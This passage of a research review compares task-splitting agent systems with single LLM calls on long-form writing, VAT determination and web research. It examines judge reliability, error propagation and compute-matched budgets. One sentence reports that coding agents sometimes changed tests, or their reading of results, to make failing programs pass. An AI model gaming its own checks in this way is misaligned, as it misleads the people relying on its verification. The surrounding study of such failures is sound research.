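2. Among the tasks that are not waiting for another, it picks the one nearest the top of the tree.
3. If that task is small enough, an agent carries it out, and the result becomes available to the tasks that depend on it.
4. If not, a planner call splits it into typed sub-tasks and adds them to the graph.
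5. The program repeats this until no tasks are left.

One published example is a 5,000-word story about a couple in a snowbound cabin. The first split produced three design tasks (characters, setting and plot) and one writing task. A second split divided the writing task into parts of 1,200, 1,500, 1,300, 500 and 500 words. The system wrote three of these parts directly and split each of the other two into six smaller tasks, some for designing a scene and some for writing it. The tree had nine design tasks, nine writing tasks and four splits, so it needed at least 22 model calls.

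Xiong and colleagues tested the method by asking for 2,000-word stories based on prompts from a fiction dataset. They compared it with a single call and with Agents' Room, a 2024 framework by Fantine Huot and colleagues that has four planning agents (for conflict, character, setting and plot) and five writing agents (one for each stage of the story from exposition to resolution), all with fixed roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each pair of stories seven times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the comparison. A statistical model turned the results into a score for each system. The ratio of two systems' scores gives the odds, ignoring ties, that the judge prefers one to the other.

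| System | Overall score, GPT-4o | Overall score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single call | 0.270 | 0.025 |
| Agents' Room | 0.869 | 0.694 |
| Heterogeneous Recursive Planning | 2.143 | 2.852 |
| The same, whole plan made in one step | 1.100 | 0.918 |
| The same, without task types | 0.717 | 0.512 |

With GPT-4o, the judge preferred the full system to the single call by about eight to one and to Agents' Room by about five to two. With Claude, it preferred the full system to the single call by over a hundred to one. Literary preferences are rarely that one-sided, so the judge may have been reacting to something obvious, such as length or the amount of detail.

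Making the whole plan in one step reduced the method's score by just under half with GPT-4o and by about two-thirds with Claude, but it still scored higher than Agents' Room. Without task types, it scored lower than Agents' Room, even though it still split tasks recursively. Repeated splitting alone was therefore not enough to beat Agents' Room, and much of the gain came from telling the planner to separate designing from writing.

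To test longer texts, the researchers chose 60 prompts and had GPT-4o write stories of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words with both split systems. At 2,000 words the two were comparable on more than half of the prompts, and the recursive system's lead grew with length. The researchers left out the single call because GPT-4o couldn't write 4,000 words in one call. The longer tests therefore compare the split systems only with each other, and the only comparison with an unsplit model is at a length that one call can produce.

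The method also did well on research reports. With GPT-4o, its average score for depth was 4.79 out of 5, against 3.74 for the same search agent without planning. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that recursion needs more computation than a single call and suggest giving simpler sub-tasks to smaller models. Their single-call baseline had no extra calls for planning or revising, so it used far less compute than the method.

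### Most of the gain in LongEval was length

Wu and colleagues tested the writing stage on its own by giving both systems the same outline. They took 50 research papers and had a model summarise each section in four or five sentences. The direct system received all the summaries and wrote the paper in one call. The plan-based system received one summary at a time, along with everything it had written so far.

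The table gives the direct score, then the plan-based score. The length score is the percentage of the requested length that the model delivered, up to 100. A higher repetition score means less repetition. The overall score is the average of the other three.

| Model | Overall | Length | Following the outline | Repetition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 61 → 82 | 21 → 93 | 82 → 87 | 82 → 66 |
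| Qwen2.5 3B | 59 → 81 | 13 → 94 | 82 → 84 | 81 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 → 82 | 15 → 93 | 81 → 85 | 85 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 → 86 | 58 → 98 | 84 → 88 | 40 → 72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52 → 73 | 17 → 75 | 71 → 71 | 67 → 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 → 79 | 28 → 89 | 78 → 79 | 69 → 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 → 81 | 55 → 97 | 86 → 86 | 50 → 60 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 55 → 71 | 17 → 75 | 75 → 78 | 73 → 60 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 56 → 72 | 18 → 75 | 75 → 81 | 75 → 62 |

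Every model's overall score rose by between 16 and 26 points. Length accounts for most of each gain, though only just over half for Qwen2.5 72B, whose output also became much less repetitive. GPT-4o's score rose by about 20 points. Length added 24, following the outline added less than two, and increased repetition subtracted about five.

By the researchers' scores, the direct text was less repetitive than the text written section by section for five of the nine models, although they describe the direct texts as highly repetitive. Those five models wrote about a fifth of the requested length or less in one call, and a short text has less room for repetition. The two largest open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote more than half the requested length in one call and repeated themselves the most. Writing section by section made their papers longer and less repetitive, which is the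 best evidence for splitting in this study.

A model that can write the full length in one call has nothing to gain on the length score.

### Ten thousand words from current models

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, ran the comparison in September 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, asking each for 10,000-word stories. Single calls still often missed the target length, with only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts and 74% of Luna's coming within 20% of it. Retrying fixed this with few extra calls, as an acceptable story took an average of 1.9 calls with DeepSeek and 1.3 with Luna.

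They compared the single call with four split systems:

- **DOME** plans five acts and extracts facts from the text into a database, which it searches before writing more.
- **StoryWriter** plans a series of events, and several agents write them with a compressed history.
- **RollSum** writes chapter by chapter from a fixed outline and rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter.
- **NSTAgent**, their own system, uses the same outlines as RollSum but replaces the summary with a structured record. The record lists each character's current situation, past events and promises the plot still has to keep. The writer can also search and reread earlier chapters.

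DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, listed the contradictions in each story and scored the writing from 1 to 10.

| System | Contradictions per 10,000 words, DeepSeek | Contradictions per 10,000 words, Luna | Quality, DeepSeek | Quality, Luna | Calls per story, DeepSeek | Cost per story, DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single call | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.71 | 9.23 | 2 | $0.02 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | 4.87 | 6.95 | 3,501 | $0.76 |
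| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.35 | 8.41 | 26 | $0.07 |
| RollSum | 9.2 | 6.7 | 8.95 | 9.23 | 40 | $0.19 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.00 | 9.26 | 68 | $0.17 |

DOME, which the researchers ran on only 20 prompts because of its cost, did worse than the single call on every measure. StoryWriter's prose was worse than the single call's with both models, and it had fewer contradictions only with Luna. The two systems that write from a fixed outline did better, but with Luna their prose was no better than the single call's. With Luna, NSTAgent's stories had about one fewer contradiction per 10,000 words than the single call's. They also had roughly half as many wrong quantities and durations, which suggests that splitting could help more with a report full of figures.

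With DeepSeek, stories from NSTAgent cost about seven times as much as stories from a single call. The single call was not given the same budget to check its own story for wrong dates and numbers.

#### Up to 100,000 words

For stories of 20,000 to 100,000 words, Wan and Chen compared only RollSum and NSTAgent. They left out the single call because they capped each call at 32,768 output tokens, including reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's output limit is about four times as high, so a single call can now be tested at 50,000 words.

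| Words | RollSum, DeepSeek | NSTAgent, DeepSeek | RollSum, Luna | NSTAgent, Luna |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The figures are contradictions per 10,000 words. The two systems follow the same outline and write one chapter at a time, so most of the difference lies in what they pass from one chapter to the next. In one of Luna's stories, an early chapter gave Dr Vale's birth year as 1961. RollSum's summary later put it at about 1963, and a chapter near the end gave her date of birth as 6 February 1963. NSTAgent restates such facts every time it updates its record, so they change less.

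The record can also preserve mistakes. In a 10,000-word horror story, NSTAgent called a bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The judge found 15 contradictions in that story and 6 in RollSum's version.

The notes are not enough on their own, either. Removing NSTAgent's tools for rereading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised contradictions in DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories from 8.4 to 9.8 per 10,000 words. Removing the notes but keeping the tools raised them to 9.4.

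### Style, dropped threads and sameness

Splitting can also introduce faults that text from a single call rarely has. Wan and Chen counted abrupt changes of style and unresolved plot threads. The table gives both counts per 10,000 words, for stories of that length.

| System | Style shifts, DeepSeek | Style shifts, Luna | Dropped threads, DeepSeek | Dropped threads, Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
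| Single call | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DOME | 1.67 | 0.75 | 1.98 | 1.15 |
| StoryWriter | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| RollSum | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| NSTAgent | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

With Luna, the single call had the fewest dropped threads and style shifts. Its lead over RollSum and NSTAgent on dropped threads is small and may be due to chance, but its stories had almost no style shifts, the kind of mismatch Yan warned of. With DeepSeek, only NSTAgent improved on the single call.

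Repetition is another risk, because each call may fall back on the same ideas. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system in which character agents propose actions, a critic checks them, and a narrator writes the story paragraph by paragraph. The characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 rounds, and the story's goals did too after about 40. So Magnet now replaces a stalled goal after 15 rounds and moves the story to a new area of the characters' lives every 40 rounds.

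Planning may provide some of its benefit even without splitting the writing. The pipeline in *Spoiler Alert* (2026) plans a story's scenes, then writes the whole story in one step. On 32 prompts, its stories had more tension than those from a plain request, and it ranked first on quality scores. But a good outline doesn't guarantee a good text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven methods, including a plain single call, on chapters and whole books. No method was consistently best, and the ranking of the outlines matched the ranking of the finished texts only moderately. The comparison is weak evidence because it scored few finished texts and used the same model to write and judge them.

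### How far the model judges can be trusted

The reputation of language models as judges of text rests on short answers. They agreed with people more than 80% of the time on a set of answers that averaged under 200 tokens. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared their judgments with experts' on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. On pairs of creative texts, which averaged about 3,500 tokens, GPT-5.2 picked the experts' favourite 53% of the time, and 57% when it had a list of criteria, while guessing would give about 50%. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, reached 64% with reasoning switched on.

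Model judges do better when the question is specific. Wan and Chen inserted 120 explicit contradictions into stories, and their judge reported all of them, even when the two statements were about 100,000 words apart. But when they inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not contradict each other, the judge reported 79% of the pairs as errors, mostly as shifts of style. It also reported each contradiction under about four error categories on average. The counts are therefore better for ranking systems than for estimating how many mistakes a story contains.

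A judge's error count also depends on how much text it reads at once. When the same judge read complete stories by an early version of NSTAgent, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, so the longer stories seemed to have about half as many errors per word. To avoid this, the researchers had the judge report errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words and use the earlier text as evidence.

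Judges can also overlook sections that don't fit together. When Wu and colleagues replaced 10% of the sections in their generated papers with sections from other papers, the judge's score for consistency fell only from 84 to 82. Replacing 30% lowered it to 65.

Length may also have biased the scores. Song lists preferences for wordy text and for a model's own output among the known biases of model judges. The split systems often write more. NSTAgent's DeepSeek stories, for example, averaged 11,365 words, about a fifth more than the single call's 9,416. The scoring prompt told the judge not to be misled by length, but the study didn't test whether this worked. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also comes from the same company as one of the two models it judged, so the Luna results deserve more weight.

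The result can even depend on whether the judge reads the whole text. Ho and colleagues compared Magnet with a single pass by Claude Opus 4.7 on stories of 20 and 100 pages, five at each length. Two smaller models scored whole stories, random sections and random sentences out of 100. Averaged over all three, Magnet scored 82.6 against 76.8 for the single pass at 20 pages, and 79.6 against 71.0 at 100. On whole stories alone, the single pass was level or slightly ahead, scoring 87.1 against 86.2 at 20 pages and 81.5 against 80.0 at 100. Magnet therefore wrote better passages but not clearly better stories, and it cost about $6 for 20 pages and $30 for 100.

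The researchers also read a sample of the judges' remarks without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with more than 80% of them. This shows that the faults the judges found were real, but not which story a reader would prefer.

Human ratings of whole stories are rare. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), readers scored 15 stories by three systems. NarraWorld, which keeps a structured memory of the story, came first overall with 84.5 out of 100. A baseline called Full Context, whose name suggests that it keeps the whole text in the model's context, scored 80.1. NarraWorld led on character, plot and style, but Full Context led on coherence and on keeping to the prompt, two of the things that outlines and memory systems are supposed to improve. The 4.4-point gap between their overall scores is smaller than the disagreement between readers, who differed by 7.5 points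 on plot and 9 on style. The automatic judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the readers' and were 5.7 points higher on average.

### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one current model and the same briefs throughout, and compare four ways of writing:

- a single call
- a single writer that spends the tree's whole budget on further drafts and revision
- one conversation that plans the text and then writes it section by section with everything in context
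- a task tree whose leaf calls see only the outline and a handoff note

Every method except the plain single call would get the same budget in money, including cached input and reasoning tokens. The texts would be 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 words, all within the output limit of a model like GPT-6 Astra. The researchers would discard any text that missed its target length by more than a few per cent, so that length couldn't sway the readers. Each brief would contain figures and requirements that a checker can look for in the result. People would read complete texts in pairs, without knowing which method produced each one, and choose the better one.

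If the tree beat the plain single call but not the writer with the same compute budget, the gain would come from the extra compute. If the single conversation did as well as the tree, the gain would come from planning, and separate contexts would add nothing. If the tree won only at 50,000 words, that would support the view that the benefit of splitting depends on length.

The main obstacle to comparing long texts is the time it takes to read them. With the usual statistical thresholds, it takes about 200 pairs of texts to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, and about 800 for a 55% preference. If each text has 10,000 words, reading 200 pairs at 250 words a minute takes about 270 hours for each comparison between methods. A research group can afford this. For example, Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 in total to annotate 640 long research reports.

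## Are mistakes caught or passed on between sub-tasks?

A reader or a model judge can find a mistake only once the text is finished. In a task tree, a program can check each result before passing it to the next call. If a mistake isn't caught then, the next call builds on it as if it were correct.

### How a wrong number moves up the tree

Suppose the town in the bus example needs 40 buses and has $18 million to spend. The leaf call on purchase prices has a price list with two electric models, a 12-metre bus at $600,000 and a 9-metre bus at $420,000. The town needs the 12-metre bus, but the call uses the price of the 9-metre bus and returns a total of $16.8 million instead of $24 million. The funding call compares that total with the budget and writes that the town needs no loan. A merge call combines both results into the costs section, and the last merge call recommends replacing the whole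 fleet at once.

The town would be $6 million short, yet nothing in the report looks wrong. The multiplication is correct, the sections agree with each other, and $16.8 million is a believable price for 40 buses. Only the first call had the price list, so the best time to catch the error was when that call passed on its result.

Agents notice obvious errors more often than subtle ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

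### Five tax decisions, divided in different ways

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, measured how the number of handoffs affects such errors. The task is to work out the value added tax on an invoice between European countries, which takes five decisions:

1. what kind of goods or services each line of the invoice covers
2. which country's rules apply
3. which rate applies
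4. whether the line is exempt
5. whether the "reverse charge" applies, which means that the business customer accounts for the tax instead of the seller

The fifth decision depends on all the others. Santos used an ordinary program to generate 40 invoices and compute the right answer to every decision, making it possible to see where each run first went wrong.

Every design used the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5), lookup tools and checks. The checks tested whether each decision was in the required format, cited a rule and agreed with the rule it cited. The designs differed only in how they divided the decisions among workers. Ordinary code passed results between workers and had them redo any result that failed a check. For comparison, a single agent without this code made all five decisions in one answer and redid the whole answer if a check failed. Each design processed every invoice five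 times, for a total of 200 runs per design.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per invoice | First error on country | First error on rate | First error on reverse charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 0.755 | 11,899 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker, all decisions | 0.720 | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers (1–2, 3–5) | 0.830 | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers (1, 2, 3–5) | 0.830 | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
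| Five workers, one decision each | 0.770 | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The last three columns count runs. The single agent's first mistake was most often the country, which was never the first mistake with two workers. With five workers, most errors were in the reverse charge, where the last worker has to reconcile four results from other calls. Splitting the task therefore removed some errors and created others, and the total was lowest with two or three workers.

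Forty invoices are too few to settle the ranking. The middle designs beat the single wide worker by 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 21 points. They beat five workers by 6 points, but the intervals for that lead include zero. None of the four main comparisons Santos fixed in advance remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Santos estimates that a conclusive study would need about 90 invoices.

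The two-worker design also used more tokens than the single agent. To match them, Santos gave the single agent fuller instructions, room for notes and three worked examples, which brought it to 13,230 tokens per invoice. It scored 0.765, 6.5 points behind the two-worker design, with an interval from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 ahead. Applying a rule set beforehand, Santos concludes that the larger prompt budget could explain the two-worker design's advantage. The extra tokens raised the single agent's accuracy by only one point, which is some evidence against that explanation. But a single agent might gain more from using the extra tokens for additional attempts than for a longer prompt.

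### Lost results and false results

Santos then introduced three kinds of fault. In the timeout test, one worker's call returned nothing. In the outage test, the rate table failed on the first lookup for eight of the 40 invoices. In the third test, code replaced one decision with a false one in the correct format. For one domestic sale of services, for example, the false record listed the customer as liable, set the tax to zero and cited the rule for business sales between EU countries.

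| Design | No fault | Timeout | Outage | False record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.780 | 0.560 |
| One worker | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.345 |
| Three workers | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.345 |
| Five workers | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.310 |

Every design recovered from timeouts and outages, because a program can easily detect a missing result and request it again. After a timeout, the one-worker design's accuracy rose by 16 points to the highest in the study. It used about 2.9 times its normal number of tokens, and Santos attributes the gain to roughly two extra complete attempts, filtered by the checks. That explanation is incomplete, since the worker's ordinary answers had all passed the same checks.

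The false record hurt every design, and it hurt those with handoffs most. The design with one worker lost 31.5 points, while those with two, three and five workers lost between 46 and 48.5. In about 78% of the runs with workers, a retry replaced the false record before the end, but most of the final answers were still wrong. Santos suggests that the replacement was sometimes wrong too, and that later workers had already used the false record.

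The single agent lost only 19.5 points, but the test favoured it. The code changed the agent's record after the agent had written its whole answer, so the agent's other decisions could not depend on the false one.

Every invoice in this test contained a false record, which is far worse than ordinary use. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of invoices affected, the three-worker design would remain more accurate than the single agent until about one invoice in four contained a false record (0.075 / (0.485 − 0.195) = 0.26). The more handoffs a system has, the more its advantage depends on keeping false records rare.

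### Letting the merge call correct the pieces

Santos's checks were code, but a merge call can also check the pieces it joins. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) tested a method that allows this in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, using Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. Like ROMA, the method splits a problem repeatedly, lets sub-problems use each other's results, and merges the solutions level by level. The workers aren't given the original problem, so each sub-problem's description has to contain all the data its worker needs. The merge call is given the parent problem, the sub-problems and their solutions, and is also told in its prompt that it can fix any mistakes it finds in the solutions.

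Letting the merge call fix mistakes works best when something is visibly missing. In one example, the planner call left out the data, so a worker was asked to reverse a list it never received. The merge call had the parent problem and solved it directly. But when a worker returned a wrong answer that looked right, the mistake often carried over to the parent problem's answer.

The researchers also prove when splitting can help at all, assuming that merging does not repair mistakes. The final answer is right only if the split, the merge and every piece are right, so its chance of being right can't exceed the chance that the split and the merge both are. If one call solves a problem 97% of the time and merging works 96% of the time, splitting makes a correct answer less likely.

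The researchers tested this on joining one letter from each word in a list, with 100 lists at each length. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting with several samples per list, from which a model call picked the most consistent answer. The table covers prompts that contained only examples from other tasks. The compute figures count each output token as three input tokens, as the researchers did.

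| Words in list | Smallest problems solved correctly | Merges correct | Whole list correct | Compute, as share of baseline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 93% | 22% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 71% | 43% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 42% | 42% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 11% | 54% |

The baseline did better on lists of up to ten words. The split system did better from 20 words on, even though it used about half the compute or less at the lengths shown. On a second task, which required replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, the split system overtook the baseline between five and seven words. These results support the view that splitting helps on longer tasks. But the split system still got only 11% of the longest lists right, because the merges became less accurate as the lists grew and the small errors of the leaf calls accumulated. The baseline may also have been weak, since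 samples of a long answer rarely agree.

### Where systems of several agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, the complete logs of a system's runs, from seven popular frameworks. Experts labelled 150 traces to work out the types of failure, and a program based on OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces. Of the failures they recorded, 44.2% came from the system's design, including poor specifications of tasks and roles, 32.3% from poor coordination between agents, and 23.5% from problems with checking.

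Those shares count failures, and one run can have several. Checking failures have the smallest share, but He (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* and found them in 55% of the traces. Many of the systems had a verifier that made only superficial checks. Adding a check against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6%.

He also estimates that about one in sixteen briefs, the instructions one agent writes for another, led to work that missed its target. The planner calls in the bus example write 20 briefs, so at that rate a little more than one would go wrong on average, and only 28% of such trees would have none go wrong. The estimate is rough because it relies mainly on one framework. He favours splitting because a worker's mistake disappears with the worker's context unless it gets into the handoff, whereas a mistake in the top call's context stays there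 for the rest of the run.

To check whether agents could have noticed their mistakes, Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to the mistake that caused it. Half of these mistakes occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed the mistake.

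The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures leave out every run that a check rescued. They also depend on one model's reading of the logs. They do show that a run can fail even when evidence of the mistake is in its context. Restarting from an earlier state would have fixed 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restarted run would have followed again.

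### Code, tests and a second opinion

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that a checker which shares the worker's blind spots leaves some errors that further rounds of correction can't remove, while an exact checker leaves none. Correlated errors cause the same problem in voting. Even an exact checker, though, catches only errors in what it compares. Santos's checks were exact, but they compared a decision with the rule it cited, not with the right answer.

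Running tests helps less when the same agent writes both the work and the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs for simulating physical structures that failed independent tests after agents had checked and submitted them. In 28.5% of cases, the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error. In 12%, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working on command-line tasks checked their work more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

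A model call with a fresh context can write better tests than the agent that built the program. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three working programs. Tests written by a verifier with a fresh context caught more of the faults than the building agent's own tests (p = 0.006). In rare cases, the verifier's tests expected the wrong result. A verifier model from another company caught no more faults.

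The advantage is smaller when a fresh call only rereads the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that were planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
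|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same conversation | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| Same conversation, second review | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |
| New conversation, with the original request | 22% | 27% | 23.8 |
| New conversation, with only the text | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |

Reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the original conversation, but not reliably better than reviewing once there. Language also confounds the comparison, since the reviews in new conversations were in English and the others were in Korean.

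More importantly, every method missed over 70% of the errors. In the earlier example of a chain of 100 steps at 99% accuracy, a check that catches nine errors in ten would raise the chance of success from 37% to 90%, but one that catches 27% would raise it only to 48%, even if it never rejected a correct result.

Planted errors may also make fresh reviewers look better than they are, because the model did not make those mistakes itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested real mistakes by having six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to medical questions about images. Each judgment took place in a fresh context with authorship hidden, yet models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it. This may be why a second company's model added nothing in Sion and April's test, where no model was reviewing its own mistakes, and it is a reason to have a different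 model review real work.

A second call of the same model can still help when it does more than reread. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, and look up a source or redo a calculation. Errors remain when a claim isn't checked or the available evidence can't settle it.

For the bus report, code should therefore do as much of the checking as possible. If the leaf call must return the model name, length and unit price along with the total, code can compare the price with the list, redo the multiplication and reject any bus shorter than 12 metres. If the brief doesn't specify a length, a fresh call that has both the price list and the town's routes can judge which bus is suitable. A reviewer that receives only the finished costs section can't judge this, because the section doesn't mention the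 longer bus.

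## Do the gains remain when compute is equal?

Checks, retries and second opinions use tokens that a single agent could also use. Developers often compare a system that splits the task with a single agent that used far less compute, so part of the reported gain may come from the extra tokens rather than the splitting.

### A 90% gain for about four times the tokens

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described how the Research feature of its Claude assistant works. A lead agent reads the question, plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns only condensed findings.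 The lead agent reads these and decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough material, another agent adds the citations.

Subagents need detailed instructions. After a short request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. That is a relative gain, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the two scores, so the success rate could have risen from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent found them by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

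Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat. A multi-agent system therefore uses roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent (15/4 = 3.75). Both figures describe typical use, so the ratio on the research test may have been different.

Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to the tokens they use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. This correlation doesn't show that a single agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. In mid-2025 a single agent would also have struggled to use that many tokens, because a long search fills its context. Splitting the work across separate contexts avoids that limit.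 Running a single agent several times from start to finish would too, but Anthropic didn't report that comparison.

By January 2026 Anthropic had become more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that splitting a task among agents uses three to ten times as many tokens as giving an equivalent task to a single agent. Some teams spent months on elaborate systems, then found that better prompting of one agent worked as well. Split systems also often take longer than a single agent because they do so much more work. Running searches in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% in 2025, but only compared with running the same searches one after another.

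Anthropic has also continued to publish BrowseComp scores for single agents and for teams. In the table, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the Claude Opus 4.6 scores come from Anthropic's corrected figures. The other two rows come from R&D World (2026), which drew on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Single agent | Several agents | Gain in points | Net reduction in failures |
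|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 82.1% | 8.1 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |

Teams still do better, by a few points. But scores alone can't show whether the lead would survive at equal compute.

### Five designs with the same reasoning budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to hold compute constant. Their study, which they revised in 2026, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, though only eight of the models on two of them. With five designs, that makes 260 configurations:

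- **Single agent:** one agent works for up to ten rounds.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and checks their results.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who also exchange some messages directly.

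All designs used the same tools and task prompts and averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst split designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best split design | Worst split design |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | -35%, independent |
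| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | -11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | -19.2%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | -2.1%, hybrid | -14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | -39.1%, hybrid | -70.0%, independent |

The centralized system raised success on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the independent agents lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all the split designs was -0.3%.

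The logs show why the two extremes differ. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralized system assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so neither job needed its own worker, and the messages about them used up the reasoning budget. On Finance Agent, one worker studied news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations. These jobs were independent, and a single agent doing them in turn explored too few sources.

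### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, but the split designs spread it over more turns, so they reasoned in much smaller pieces. The reported coordination overhead, 58% for independent agents and up to 515% for the hybrid design, measures extra turns rather than extra tokens. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the hybrid system 44.3, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and about 110 for the hybrid system.

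Total compute was probably not equal, though, because each turn reprocesses its context and those input tokens don't count as reasoning. The study reports successes per 1,000 tokens. Dividing each design's success rate by that figure gives a rough estimate of its token use relative to the single agent.

| Design | Turns | Overhead | Average success | Successes per 1,000 tokens | Estimated tokens, single agent = 1 |
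|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 13.6 | 4.8 |

The limits on rounds differed too. The single agent could take ten, while the centralized system's three workers could take 45 between them.

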